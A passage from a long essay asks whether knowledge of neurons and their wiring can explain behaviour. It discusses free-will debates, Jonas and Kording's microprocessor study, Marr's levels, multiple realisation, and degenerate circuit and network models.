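Much simpler actions raise a similar question. *A Hard Scientific Quest* (Bizzi and Ajemian, 2015) gives the example of someone at a desk turning from a computer to pick up a cup of coffee. This uses at least thirty muscles, from the eyes to the fingers, and each muscle has many fibres with their own nerve supply. Experiments suggest that interneurons in the spinal cord form modules, each of which activates a particular set of muscles. The brain can then combine modules instead of controlling every fibre separately.

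This explains how the body carries out a movement, but not why the person reached for the coffee. Bizzi and Ajemian, in a passage Chomsky quotes, write that neuroscientists have some idea of the puppet and its strings but "lack insight into the mind of the puppeteer". They present the image as fanciful, just after saying that the details need more work. Chomsky treats the passage as evidence of a deeper mystery, and speech as a more dramatic case of it.

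Whether it is evidence of that depends on what the puppeteer is supposed to be. If it is the rest of the brain, it consists of more neurons, which researchers can study as they studied the spinal cord. If it is something apart from the brain, such as a mind, someone would still have to explain why it pulls one string and not another.

The image also suggests that an action starts in one place. Schurger and Uithol imagine researchers who have detailed recordings of everything that happens in a brain from deliberation to muscle contraction. The researchers can play the recordings backwards and zoom in as far as they like to look for the event that is the intention to move. They might well not find one. In a brain full of loops, each event has many earlier causes in different places, and neither the steady push nor the noise in the accumulator model is the intention by itself. If so, the search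 could fail even with complete recordings, because no single event plays the puppeteer's role.

Chomsky's case for a permanent limit differs from Descartes's. Human minds are biological organs, and like other organs they may be unable to do certain things. Carchidi presents this as a possible fact about human thinking, without suggesting that free speech is especially profound or divine. On this view, a brain may produce speech by an entirely physical process that people can't understand. That would limit explanation, but the parts could still determine the behaviour, and a simulation could even reproduce it. However, nobody knows where the limits of human understanding are. For about three centuries after Descartes, unboundedness seemed as mysterious as the free use of language does now.

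### Sapolsky and Mitchell

Two biologists who both think the mind depends on the brain reached opposite conclusions about free will in books published in 2023. Robert Sapolsky of Stanford University argued in *Determined* that people have no free will, while Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin argued in *Free Agents* that they do and that it evolved.

Sapolsky argues that a person's action depends on their hormones that morning, their childhood, conditions in the womb, their genes, and even whether their ancestors were farmers or herders. He thinks the person's intention has causes too, and in an interview discussed in Why Evolution Is True's *Robert Sapolsky gets interviewed about his new book on free will* (2023), he asks where it came from. Libet's question, whether the brain starts to act before the person intends to, matters little on this view, because the intention has causes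 either way. Sapolsky writes that anyone who wants to establish free will must show him a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on its biological past.

In *Determined*, Robert Sapolsky illustrates determinism with a graduation ceremony where a man is collecting rubbish. If the man and a graduate had swapped genes, conditions in the womb and childhoods, Sapolsky argues, each would be in the other's place. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replies, in a review also titled *Determined*, that the story shows what determinism would imply without showing that it is true. Whether brains work deterministically is still an open scientific question, and some neuroscientists think they don't.

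Even if Sapolsky is right, the causes he describes go far beyond the wiring of a brain. Philip Badger, in *Determined by Robert Sapolsky*, calls Sapolsky's determinism "hard" but non-reductive. Someone could accept it completely and still doubt that anyone will ever derive behaviour from a connectome.

Mitchell thinks the lowest level of description doesn't settle what an animal does. Because neurons are noisy, he argues, the same physical situation could lead to more than one outcome, and the organism as a whole helps settle which. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) propose eight criteria for an organism to be a cause in its own right. One is low-level indeterminacy. Others require the organism to keep itself going by managing its own energy, persist over time, be active without prompting, and be so integrated that its behaviour can't be credited to separate parts.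 Potter and Mitchell aim to explain how the organism can be a cause without adding anything to physics.

Much of this argument depends on noise, as a published exchange shows. One of Mitchell's critics accepted that people act for reasons but held that the outcome is still determined. Mitchell replied that if the components are noisy, only higher-level constraints could make behaviour determinate, so the critic was really defending a "top-down cognitive determinism".

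The reply is ingenious, but noisy parts can also produce reliable behaviour simply because their noise averages out. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a 50% chance of firing at a given moment, independently of one another. The number that fire will average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1% of that average. A muscle that responds to the total will behave almost the same way every time, even though nobody could predict whether any single neuron will fire. Mitchell could answer that evolution arranged the neurons so that their noise averages out, and that this arrangement is a higher-level constraint. The disagreement is then about whether an arrangement of parts is a cause in addition to the parts, which is the problem of causal exclusion.

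Mitchell's account also has to explain where free will begins. Scene4, an arts magazine, points out that a nematode changes itself in response to its conditions, yet no one would say it exercises a will. Mitchell thinks free will depends on neural resources for conscious, rational control, which a worm presumably lacks. But then those resources account for much of what the argument seemed to attribute to noise and wholeness.

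### Determinism without prediction

Sapolsky's view may suggest that someone with enough data could predict what a person will do. Fischer distinguishes this predictability from determinism, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

The chaotic rule from the discussion of fly turns, 4x(1 − x), shows how far apart they can be, because it has an exact solution. If the starting number is sin²θ, for some angle θ, then the result after n steps is

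xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

Each step doubles the angle, and therefore any error in it. Forecasting ten steps further requires knowing the starting angle about a thousand times more precisely, or to three more decimal places. Forecasting a hundred steps further requires about thirty more places. Long forecasts therefore fail even though the formula gives the complete rule.

The failure is practical, because someone who knew the starting number exactly could calculate every later one. Even someone with a rough measurement can predict the long-run pattern, in which a third of the results fall below 0.25. The example also weakens the case for a mystery about speech, since failing to predict what someone will say is not evidence that their words lack a sufficient cause.

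### Does noise make anyone free?

Many physicists think that some quantum events are truly random, but Sapolsky objects to the idea that this randomness could rescue free will from any threat from determinism. According to Information Philosopher's *Robert M. Sapolsky*, one of his objections concerns "bubbling up", or whether such tiny events could have effects large enough to change what someone does. The other, which Fischer also raises, is that a random event isn't under anyone's control.

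Mitchell's argument requires true physical indeterminacy, but not a quantum event that makes a decision. Recordings of noisy neurons don't establish that indeterminacy, because a fully determined process like the chaotic rule would look noisy too.

Suppose the indeterminacy is real. Anna is torn between taking a job abroad and staying at home, and a few ion channels in her brain happen to open and tip her towards going. If the channels had not opened, she would have chosen to stay. Her reasons are the same in both cases, so nothing about Anna explains the difference between them. The philosopher Robert Kane, who thinks that chaos in the brain may amplify quantum randomness, replies that she has good reasons for both options, so she acts for her own reasons whichever she chooses. That seems right, but then it is her reasons that make the choice hers, and chance only determines which option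 she takes.

One can check this by imagining that a chaotic process with the same statistics replaces the truly random one. Anna would weigh the same options for the same reasons and go abroad equally often, and neither she nor anyone watching could tell the difference. Mitchell can reply that indeterminacy was only supposed to leave room for the organism to act, not to be the freedom itself. But he still has to show that the organism, rather than chance, settles what the indeterminacy leaves open.

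### Whose act is it?

Sapolsky also assumes that if neurons and their history caused an action, the person didn't freely choose it. Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both exist, reject this assumption. Fischer objects that Sapolsky defines free will in a way that rules out compatibilism, and so never argues against it.

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Daniel Dennett (2019) separates causation from control. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't steer it after letting go, whereas a drone pilot watches where the drone goes and corrects its course. A person's childhood is more like the throw, because it helped to cause what the person does today but can't correct it. The person can, and Dennett takes free will to be a particularly powerful ability to control oneself in this way. He accepts the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet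 is free as long as he loves his strings, but adds that loving them includes guarding them against anyone who wants to pull them.

John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he likes and stays to talk, without knowing that he can't leave. He stays because he wants to, even though he has no alternative. In Fischer's own account, this kind of freedom is enough, provided that the process behind the action responds to reasons. A woman who takes an umbrella because the forecast is for rain would leave it behind if the forecast were for sun. During an epileptic seizure, her arm would move whatever reasons she had to keep it still. Both movements have neural causes, and a complete account of her brain would show why only the first depends on her reasons. On this view, the mechanism explains her free action, and discovering it doesn't make the action less free.

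As doctors learned the causes of epilepsy, people stopped blaming those who have it. Sapolsky wants to extend this to all behaviour and replace punishment with something like quarantine. Fischer objects that epilepsy excuses people because of the kind of cause it is, not merely because their behaviour has a cause.

Compatibilism is hardest to defend when someone else has designed a person's reasons. A surgeon might secretly rewire a woman's brain so that she values money above everything. Afterwards she weighs reasons carefully and would change her plans if the facts changed, but it is hard to see her greed as her own. An incompatibilist can ask how an ordinary upbringing differs, since she didn't choose that either. One common reply is that the process behind her decisions must have become hers through years of acting on her values and revising some of them, and the surgeon bypassed those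 years. Another is that she does act freely after the operation, and the wrong lies in what the surgeon did. A full record of her brain and its history would show exactly what the surgeon changed, but not which reply is right.

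## Does knowing every part amount to understanding?

Nobody has complete data on a brain, so when neuroscientists fail to explain a behaviour, it is hard to tell whether they lack data or lack a way to make sense of the data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) separated the two problems by studying a computer chip as if it were an animal's brain. Engineers already understand the chip, so the researchers could check whether the usual methods of neuroscience lead to the right answer.

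### A chip treated as a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. An earlier team had removed the casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every connection, much as anatomists map a brain. A program can use this map and the rule each transistor follows to calculate the voltage on every wire. The simulated chip runs an old video game when given the game's code.

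This chip's behaviour can be derived from its wiring, the transistor rule and the stored program, and the wiring map was essential to the derivation. The remaining question is whether someone with all this information could also explain how the chip works.

Engineers explain the chip's operation as a cycle in which it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the chip, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead anyone to this explanation.

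Their "behaviours" were ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing.

### What the methods found

The researchers damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the chip never drew its first picture. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while damaging the rest made no difference. Each transistor is part of something simple, such as an adder, that any game might use, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude that some of the 186 are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Suppose the damage makes an adder fail only when it has to carry a 1. It will then stop only the games that need such a sum before their first picture.

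Neuroscientists also describe neurons by their tuning, meaning how the firing rate changes with some feature such as brightness. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a pulse, and compared the rate of pulses with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew that none of the five they showed as examples was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably appeared because the chip was doing different calculations at different stages of the game, and those stages also differed in brightness.

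They next looked for transistors that switched together. Most pairs among 64 transistors were barely correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them switched at once. Weak correlations can add up. If every pair among 64 equally variable units has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of their total activity is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and have often hoped it would reveal how the neurons interact, but it revealed very little about the chip.

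Averaging the activity over small regions, as an electrode does in brain tissue, produced brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then applied Granger causality to these averages to test which regions influence which. This method counts region X as influencing region Y if X's past activity improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. In *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

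Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors together, describing their activity as mixtures of a few shared patterns. They settled on six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and one of which followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Both signals are real parts of how the chip works, but the researchers recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Even then, the patterns did not reveal the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions.

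Jonas and Kording suggested several reasons for the failure. They had recorded little more than the games starting up, so their data missed much of what the chip can do. Their last method allowed only linear relations, although transistors combine signals nonlinearly. The chip is also organised as a hierarchy, with gates inside adders inside an arithmetic unit, and their methods did not look for that structure. One can add that a transistor may serve a different instruction from one moment to the next, so averaging its activity over time mixes many jobs together.

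### Is the chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved over millions of years. Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A chip can run any number of programs without changing its hardware, but learning changes a brain's hardware.

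Jonas and Kording replied that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and only a few thousand parts, and experimenters can measure or alter any part. If the methods fail under these conditions, it is not obvious why they should succeed on a brain.

This does not fully answer Sejnowski's point about software, which a neuroscientist who blogs as vigji develops further in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*. Engineers deliberately make the levels of a computer independent so that game programmers don't have to think about transistors, and so a single transistor's activity has little to do with anything on the screen. Learning, in contrast, gradually adjusts the parts of a brain according to how well the whole performs. This may tie individual neurons more closely to things that matter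 to the animal, which would explain why researchers have found neurons that respond to a particular actress. Training adjusts artificial networks in a similar way, and researchers have found interpretable features and circuits in some of them.

If this is right, tuning curves and lesions may reveal more about a brain than about a chip. But vigji offers this as a guess and accepts that nobody can yet fully explain how a brain or a language model gets from its starting conditions to an outcome. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* proposes a fairer test of the same methods on trained artificial networks, where experimenters can also measure everything.

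Other critics objected to the choice of behaviour. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), pointed out that nobody was playing the games, so the researchers had recorded only fragments of activity. Jonas and Kording acknowledged this limit. Their simulator was too slow for anyone to play for long, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware. But Krakauer and colleagues thought recording a complete game would not have helped. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then look for the parts of the chip that meet those needs.

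Better experiments were also possible. If the chip had repeated a single sum, damaging a transistor would have shown whether the sum depended on that transistor. The online course neuro4ml suggests recording only while a player tries to move left, and damaging several parts at once. The second suggestion matters most when either of two parts can do the same job, because removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary.

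Jonas and Kording had already called for experiments that isolate one computation, while warning that few tasks use only one part of what a brain does. They concluded that the current approaches would not succeed, not that the chip or the brain is impossible to understand. Their result is evidence against expecting the engineers' explanation to emerge from enough data. It is not evidence against reductionism, because that explanation is entirely about parts and how they interact.

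### Marr's three levels

The engineers' account fits a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. He distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry it out.

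Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the levels with a barn owl hunting in the dark. The computational problem is to tell how far to the left or right a sound is. The owl has two ears, and a sound from the right reaches the right ear first. For a distant sound, a simple formula gives the difference in arrival time:

Δt = d sin θ / c

Here d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle of the sound from straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound. If the ears were 5 centimetres apart, a sound 30 degrees to the right would reach the right ear about 73 millionths of a second before the left. The formula shows that the time difference contains the information the owl needs, but not how an owl could use it.

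In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for finding the direction of a sound. It uses a row of detectors, each of which receives a signal from both ears and responds most when the two arrive together. The signals travel along lines of different lengths, so the delay added by the lines differs from detector to detector. For the sound at 30 degrees, the two signals coincide at the detector whose line from the right ear is 73 millionths of a second slower than its line from the left. The position of the most active detector therefore gives the direction of the sound.

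At the implementation level, later experiments largely confirmed that the barn owl's brain contains such delay lines and detectors. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit, so knowing the problem is not enough to identify the algorithm.

Marr thought it much harder to work out an algorithm from the neurons than from the problem they solve. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Research on the owl supports his view, because physiologists knew what to look for from Jeffress's earlier description. But wiring can sometimes suggest the algorithm. Researchers inferred the fly's toggle switch between two visual channels from the connectome, although they already knew that both channels carry information about fly-sized objects.

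### Behaviour before neurons

Krakauer and colleagues build on Marr to argue that, in most cases, researchers should analyse a behaviour before looking for its neural basis. They consider experiments on neurons the right way to test causes, but they object that many neuroscientists collect neural data first and add a simple behavioural task as an afterthought.

One example is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Patients lose cells that produce dopamine, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their speed for a time. This shows that losing dopamine slows patients, but not why. Behavioural experiments in 2007 pointed to an unconscious loss of motivation, which makes fast movements seem not worth the effort, rather than a need to move slowly to stay accurate. Other researchers later designed similar experiments for mice and found cells in the striatum, a region deep in the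 brain, whose activity varied with the vigour of movement. Suppressing those cells reduced that vigour.

The dopamine explanation was true throughout. The behavioural work added what the dopamine was doing, and told the later researchers what to measure.

Marr's early work makes the recommended order look less strict. Before he proposed the levels, he tried to work out from the circuitry of the cerebellum how people learn from errors in their movements. Krakauer and colleagues accept that this research made considerable progress. They reply that when people adapt to a disturbance, they combine several processes, including learning from error, learning from reward and deliberate strategy. Together, these can look like learning from error alone, and it took behavioural experiments to separate them. The circuit was a reasonable place to start, but it explained only part of people's behaviour.

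### Words that sound like explanations

Krakauer and colleagues also criticise the way neuroscience papers typically report that a circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" a behaviour. They call these filler verbs because such verbs restate the correlation or causal result in words that sound more like an explanation.

The criticism is most clearly right about correlations. The tuned transistors correlated with brightness, but it would have been false to write that they "underlie" it. An intervention can show that a circuit causes a behaviour, so a verb such as "produces" can then be accurate, but it still doesn't describe the steps between the two.

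A related mistake, which philosophers call the mereological fallacy, is to credit a part with something that only the whole can do. Mirror neurons, the standard example, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Some researchers inferred that the neurons understand the other animal's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural test had established that the monkey understood anything. Even if it did, the understanding would belong to the monkey, not to its neurons.

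This is a useful warning about language, but it does little to refute reductionism. A reductionist can agree that neurons don't understand intentions and still expect neurons to explain how a monkey does. In the same way, no single air sac in a lung breathes, yet the air sacs, muscles and airways together explain breathing.

### Switching behaviour on and off

Reductionists can point out that experiments on neurons now do more than find correlations. Flies extended the proboscis when researchers used light to activate certain types of neuron. Worms no longer sped up after a touch on the tail once biologists had killed their PVC neurons. The philosopher John Bickle, whom Krakauer and colleagues cite as an opponent, argues that such methods reveal causes directly and that molecular biology should be the model for explanation in neuroscience.

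These results provide knowledge that can guide medical treatment and help predict what will happen if someone activates or removes the same neurons again. By the standard used for the knee jerk, they are also part of an explanation, because they show how the behaviour would differ if something changed.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that knowing how to start a behaviour can fall far short of knowing the rules for carrying it out. Someone who knows which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis could not use that knowledge alone to program a robot to decide when to feed. Similarly, Jonas and Kording found 1,560 transistors in the chip that could each switch off every game, but they did not learn from this how the chip runs a game.

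A reductionist can answer that researchers should keep intervening at each step until the whole route is clear. Walter Heiligenberg came close to this with weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they produce. If two fish use the same frequency, each disrupts the other's sensing, so they shift their frequencies apart. Heiligenberg traced the circuit from the sensory cells to the motor output, and Krakauer and colleagues call the result perhaps the most complete understanding of any vertebrate circuit.

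Krakauer and his colleagues count Heiligenberg's work on electric fish as a success for their own approach, because earlier researchers had already analysed the behaviour. Those researchers had recorded a fish's electric field, shifted its frequency slightly and played it back, which reliably made the fish change its own frequency. For years afterwards, experimenters mostly applied distortions across the whole fish. Studies of hunting later showed that prey distort only a small part of the field. When experimenters imitated this, they found that the hindbrain processes the two kinds of signal differently. Heiligenberg's work supports Krakauer's advice to study behaviour first, but the successful explanation is still about neurons, as reductionists hope.

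### A diagram for "justice"

John Krakauer went further in a podcast interview with Jim Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2026). He said that anyone who sees a diagram of the stretch reflex can see why the leg kicks, but he doubts that there will be an equivalent diagram for understanding the word "justice". Scientists might have to settle for knowing which parts of the brain a person needs to understand the word, and discuss the understanding itself in psychological terms.

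He compares connectomes to a library, which is valuable to someone who arrives with a hypothesis about a particular behaviour. But he rejects the idea that looking at the wiring alone will supply the explanation.

Krakauer's doubt about justice rests partly on his being unable to imagine an explanation, which is weak evidence that none is possible. Rutt objected that people once thought life required a special force. Krakauer answered that scientists still don't agree on a definition of life. But biologists have explained much about heredity and digestion without one. Krakauer's own method suggests breaking the understanding of justice into smaller abilities, such as telling a fair division from an unfair one, and looking for the mechanism of each.

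However, a mechanism for even one of these abilities might involve millions of connections. A diagram that size could be perfectly accurate without giving anyone the insight that the reflex diagram does. Whether neurons can explain the behaviour in Krakauer's sense would then depend on whether a much shorter description exists.

### Understanding the recipe instead

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that complex abilities may have no short description. They compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that plays Go stores what it has learned in a very large number of weights, and simplifying it too far makes it play badly.

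Much of what people know seems hard to compress in the same way. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a working model of that adult's knowledge has to contain them.

What is short is the recipe that produces the network. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, although the trained network has millions of weights. The recipe specifies the architecture, an objective that measures how wrong the outputs are, and a learning rule that changes the weights to reduce the error. A common rule is

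new w = w − η × dL/dw

where w is a weight, L is the error and η is the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight that multiplies its input. Its input is 2 and its output should be 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. With η = 0.05, the rule changes the weight to 1.8, then to 2.28, and eventually to almost exactly 3. Anyone who knows the recipe and the example can explain why the weight ended up there. The rule is no longer for a network with a million weights, but the number of things it has learned is much greater.

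Lillicrap and Kording conclude that understanding a network currently means understanding its architecture, objective and learning rule, because engineers can use these to change it or build a better one. They propose the same for brains. The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, and by a common estimate a human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. It can specify general anatomy and rules for learning, and these might be simple enough to understand. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) uses a similar division and adds the training data, which correspond to an animal's experience.

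Some neuroscientists hope for an intermediate level of description, as in the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complex abilities. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and keep traces of events from early in the animal's life. Lillicrap and Kording accept that brains might be more modular than artificial networks, and so easier to summarise, and that someone may yet find a readable description of a trained network.

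Their proposal explains why a network is good at its task much better than it explains why the network does a particular thing. If a network labels one photograph of a cat as a dog, the learning rule alone doesn't explain the error, because the same rule applies to every photograph it labels correctly. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models of the fly's visual system are a clearer example. The same recipe produced T4c cells that preferred opposite directions in different models, so to find out why T4c preferred one direction in a particular model, one would have to look at that model's parameters.

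## Do higher-level causes explain what neurons cannot?

Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models of the fly's visual system detected motion almost equally well, although some cells responded in opposite ways in different models. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued against reductionism on the grounds that if many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour or mental state, a description of any one mechanism misses what they all have in common. Some add that beliefs and intentions are themselves causes, as are the neurons that make them up.

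### The argument from multiple realisation

In the 1950s and 1960s, identity theorists held that every kind of mental state simply is some kind of brain state, as lightning is a kind of electrical discharge. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses can probably all feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in three steps:

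1. Different kinds of physical state can realise the same kind of mental state, such as pain.
2. A kind of mental state that different kinds of physical state can realise is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

The conclusion follows from the premises. One counterexample is enough, because the identity theorists meant their claim to cover every kind of mental state.

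Jerry Fodor extended the argument in "Special Sciences" (1974) by distinguishing types from tokens. If two people believe that it will rain, they share one type of belief but each has a separate token of it. Fodor accepted that every token of a mental state is a physical event, but he denied that every type in psychology matches a type in physics. He thought Nagel's kind of reduction needed such matches for its bridge laws. A bridge law for pain would have to link it to a long list of alternative physical states, such as one in humans, another in octopuses and another in robots. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would correspond to a kind that any physical science recognises.

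Zenon Pylyshyn applied the argument to behaviour in 1984. In his example, an American pedestrian sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A physiologist could trace the neurons and muscles that led to this particular call, but people can learn the number, notice a crash and press the keys in many physically different ways. The rule that covers all these cases is stated in terms of what people see, know and intend. A perfect simulation of the pedestrian's brain would also produce the last digit, so Pylyshyn's point is about explanation, not about whether the parts determine the call.

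### Kim, Bechtel and Mundale, and Polger and Shapiro

Jaegwon Kim accepted that different kinds of brain can realise the same mental state, but thought that reduction could proceed one kind of creature at a time. Physicists count temperature as a successful reduction, even though it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, is something slightly different in a solid, and exists even in a vacuum, which has no molecules. Psychology could likewise have one bridge law for humans and another for octopuses.

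Kim also used Putnam's premise to argue against a general science of pain. Scientists group things by what they can cause, and he held that each instance of pain can cause only what its physical state can cause. If the physical states have different effects in humans and octopuses, pain isn't a single scientific kind.

Local reductions may have to be limited to a single person at a single time. After an injury, for instance, a different part of a person's brain may take over a function, so the same mental state might have different physical bases before and after. Bickle replied that a gas at a steady temperature also passes through countless arrangements of molecules. It does, but physicists know that those arrangements share the same average kinetic energy. Whether the different physical bases of a mental state share anything comparable is an empirical question.

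William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the evidence for multiple realisation comes from describing mental states in less detail than brain states. Philosophers describe pain so broadly that humans and octopuses share it, but describe brains so finely that no two are alike. Bechtel and Mundale thought that at a matching level of detail, the same kinds of brain state do recur across species. Neuroscientists rely on this when they study human vision by experimenting on macaques. Kenneth Aizawa disputed Bechtel and Mundale's argument in *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009). The success of research on macaques is better evidence of similarity among primates than between humans and octopuses.

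Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro also question the premise. In an earlier paper, Shapiro argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't different realisations of a corkscrew, because the metals don't differ in any way that matters for pulling out a cork. Polger and Shapiro count two things as different realisations only if they do the same job by relevantly different means. They write in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* that evidence of such cases is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed.

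Shapiro added a dilemma. If two mechanisms share the features that matter, they are not different realisations. If they share few of them, there may be little to say about both except something dull, such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Octopus and human eyes show how a claimed example of multiple realisation can fail, because their functions are similar but not the same. Both let an animal see, but they have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different light and at different speeds.

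Pylyshyn's example of a pedestrian better supports the view that higher-level causes explain what neurons cannot. "People who see a crash and know the emergency number tend to dial it" is a useful generalisation, even if their brains differ in many ways.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Most of these arguments rely on examples whose mechanisms nobody has counted. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, counted them for a simplified model of the pyloric rhythm. The model has three neurons: a pacemaker that fires in bursts and two followers, LP and PY. All the synapses are inhibitory. The pacemaker silences both followers, and when it stops, LP rebounds with a burst, followed by PY.

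The researchers made five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different currents flowing through their membranes. There were seven synapses. The three onto PY could have any of six strengths, and the other four any of five, from no effect to one that almost fixed the voltage of the receiving cell. Every combination gives

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 networks.

In 4,047,375 of the networks, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the normal range. These networks included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance)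 in only 0.1% of these networks, and it is weak in real animals too.

This result also held under a stricter standard for "the same rhythm". Prinz and colleagues picked three successful networks and looked for others whose rhythms differed from theirs by less than 10% in every feature. They found 534 matches for one, 633 for another and 207 for the third, and the strengths of most synapses still varied across their whole range.

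These networks meet Polger and Shapiro's standard better than the corkscrews do, because synaptic strength affects the rhythm. But all of them work in broadly the same way, with a pacemaker inhibiting two followers that rebound in turn. They count as one realisation if described at that level, but as 452,516 if described by their conductances. Bechtel and Mundale's question about the right level of detail therefore arises even within a single circuit.

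The rhythm still depends on the parts. About 98% of the combinations failed to produce it, and in every network the neurons and synapses determined what happened. But one cannot infer the parameters from the rhythm. A model built by averaging measurements from several animals can also fail. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 12. One animal might have strengths of 2 and 6 and another 6 and 2, but their averages, 4 and 4, have a product of 16, so the model would not produce the rhythm.

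The count comes from a simulation, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Some of the successful networks may never occur in a lobster. Prinz and colleagues noted that a real circuit also has to work under many neuromodulators, which might rule out more combinations. Experiments do support the general idea, however. Physiologists had already found that a particular current in the same identified neuron can vary severalfold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, connected real crab neurons to a simulated one. Although the real neurons varied widely, the pairs could produce similar activity once the researchers adjusted the artificial synapses and one added current.

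### What the different versions share

A reductionist would like to find something that plays the role of average energy in a gas. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate for single neurons. When a neuron's voltage changes, its currents respond by either opposing the change or adding to it. The paper summarises this feedback with three numbers, for fast, slow and very slow responses, all taken near the voltage at which the neuron fires. They capture most of what a model neuron does when left alone. For example, the neuron usually fires in bursts if the slow value is negative, and fires single pulses if it is positive.

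This also explains why so many sets of conductances work. A neuron with eight conductances has to satisfy only three conditions, so one can choose most of the conductances at random and adjust the rest to compensate. Brandoit and colleagues used this method to generate many different neurons with nearly the same activity.

The three numbers describe a neuron at a higher level than its separate conductances, but anyone who knows the conductances can calculate the numbers. So for simulated neurons, multiple realisation and reduction are compatible. The analogy with temperature is imperfect because different sets of three numbers can also produce the same firing, and because nobody has a similar summary for a belief.

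Trained artificial networks allow the same comparison for more complicated tasks. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks, whose units are connected in loops, on four tasks. One task required the network to remember whether the last signal on each of several channels was +1 or −1. In the basic experiment, they trained 50 networks of 128 units on each task, starting from different random weights, and measured how much the networks differed at three levels.

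They compared weights after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, since the numbering of units is arbitrary. They compared dynamics by fitting a simple rule to each network for how its activity changes from one step to the next, then comparing the rules. They compared behaviour by measuring how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than any in training.

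| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Training that reshapes internal features more | smaller | larger | larger |
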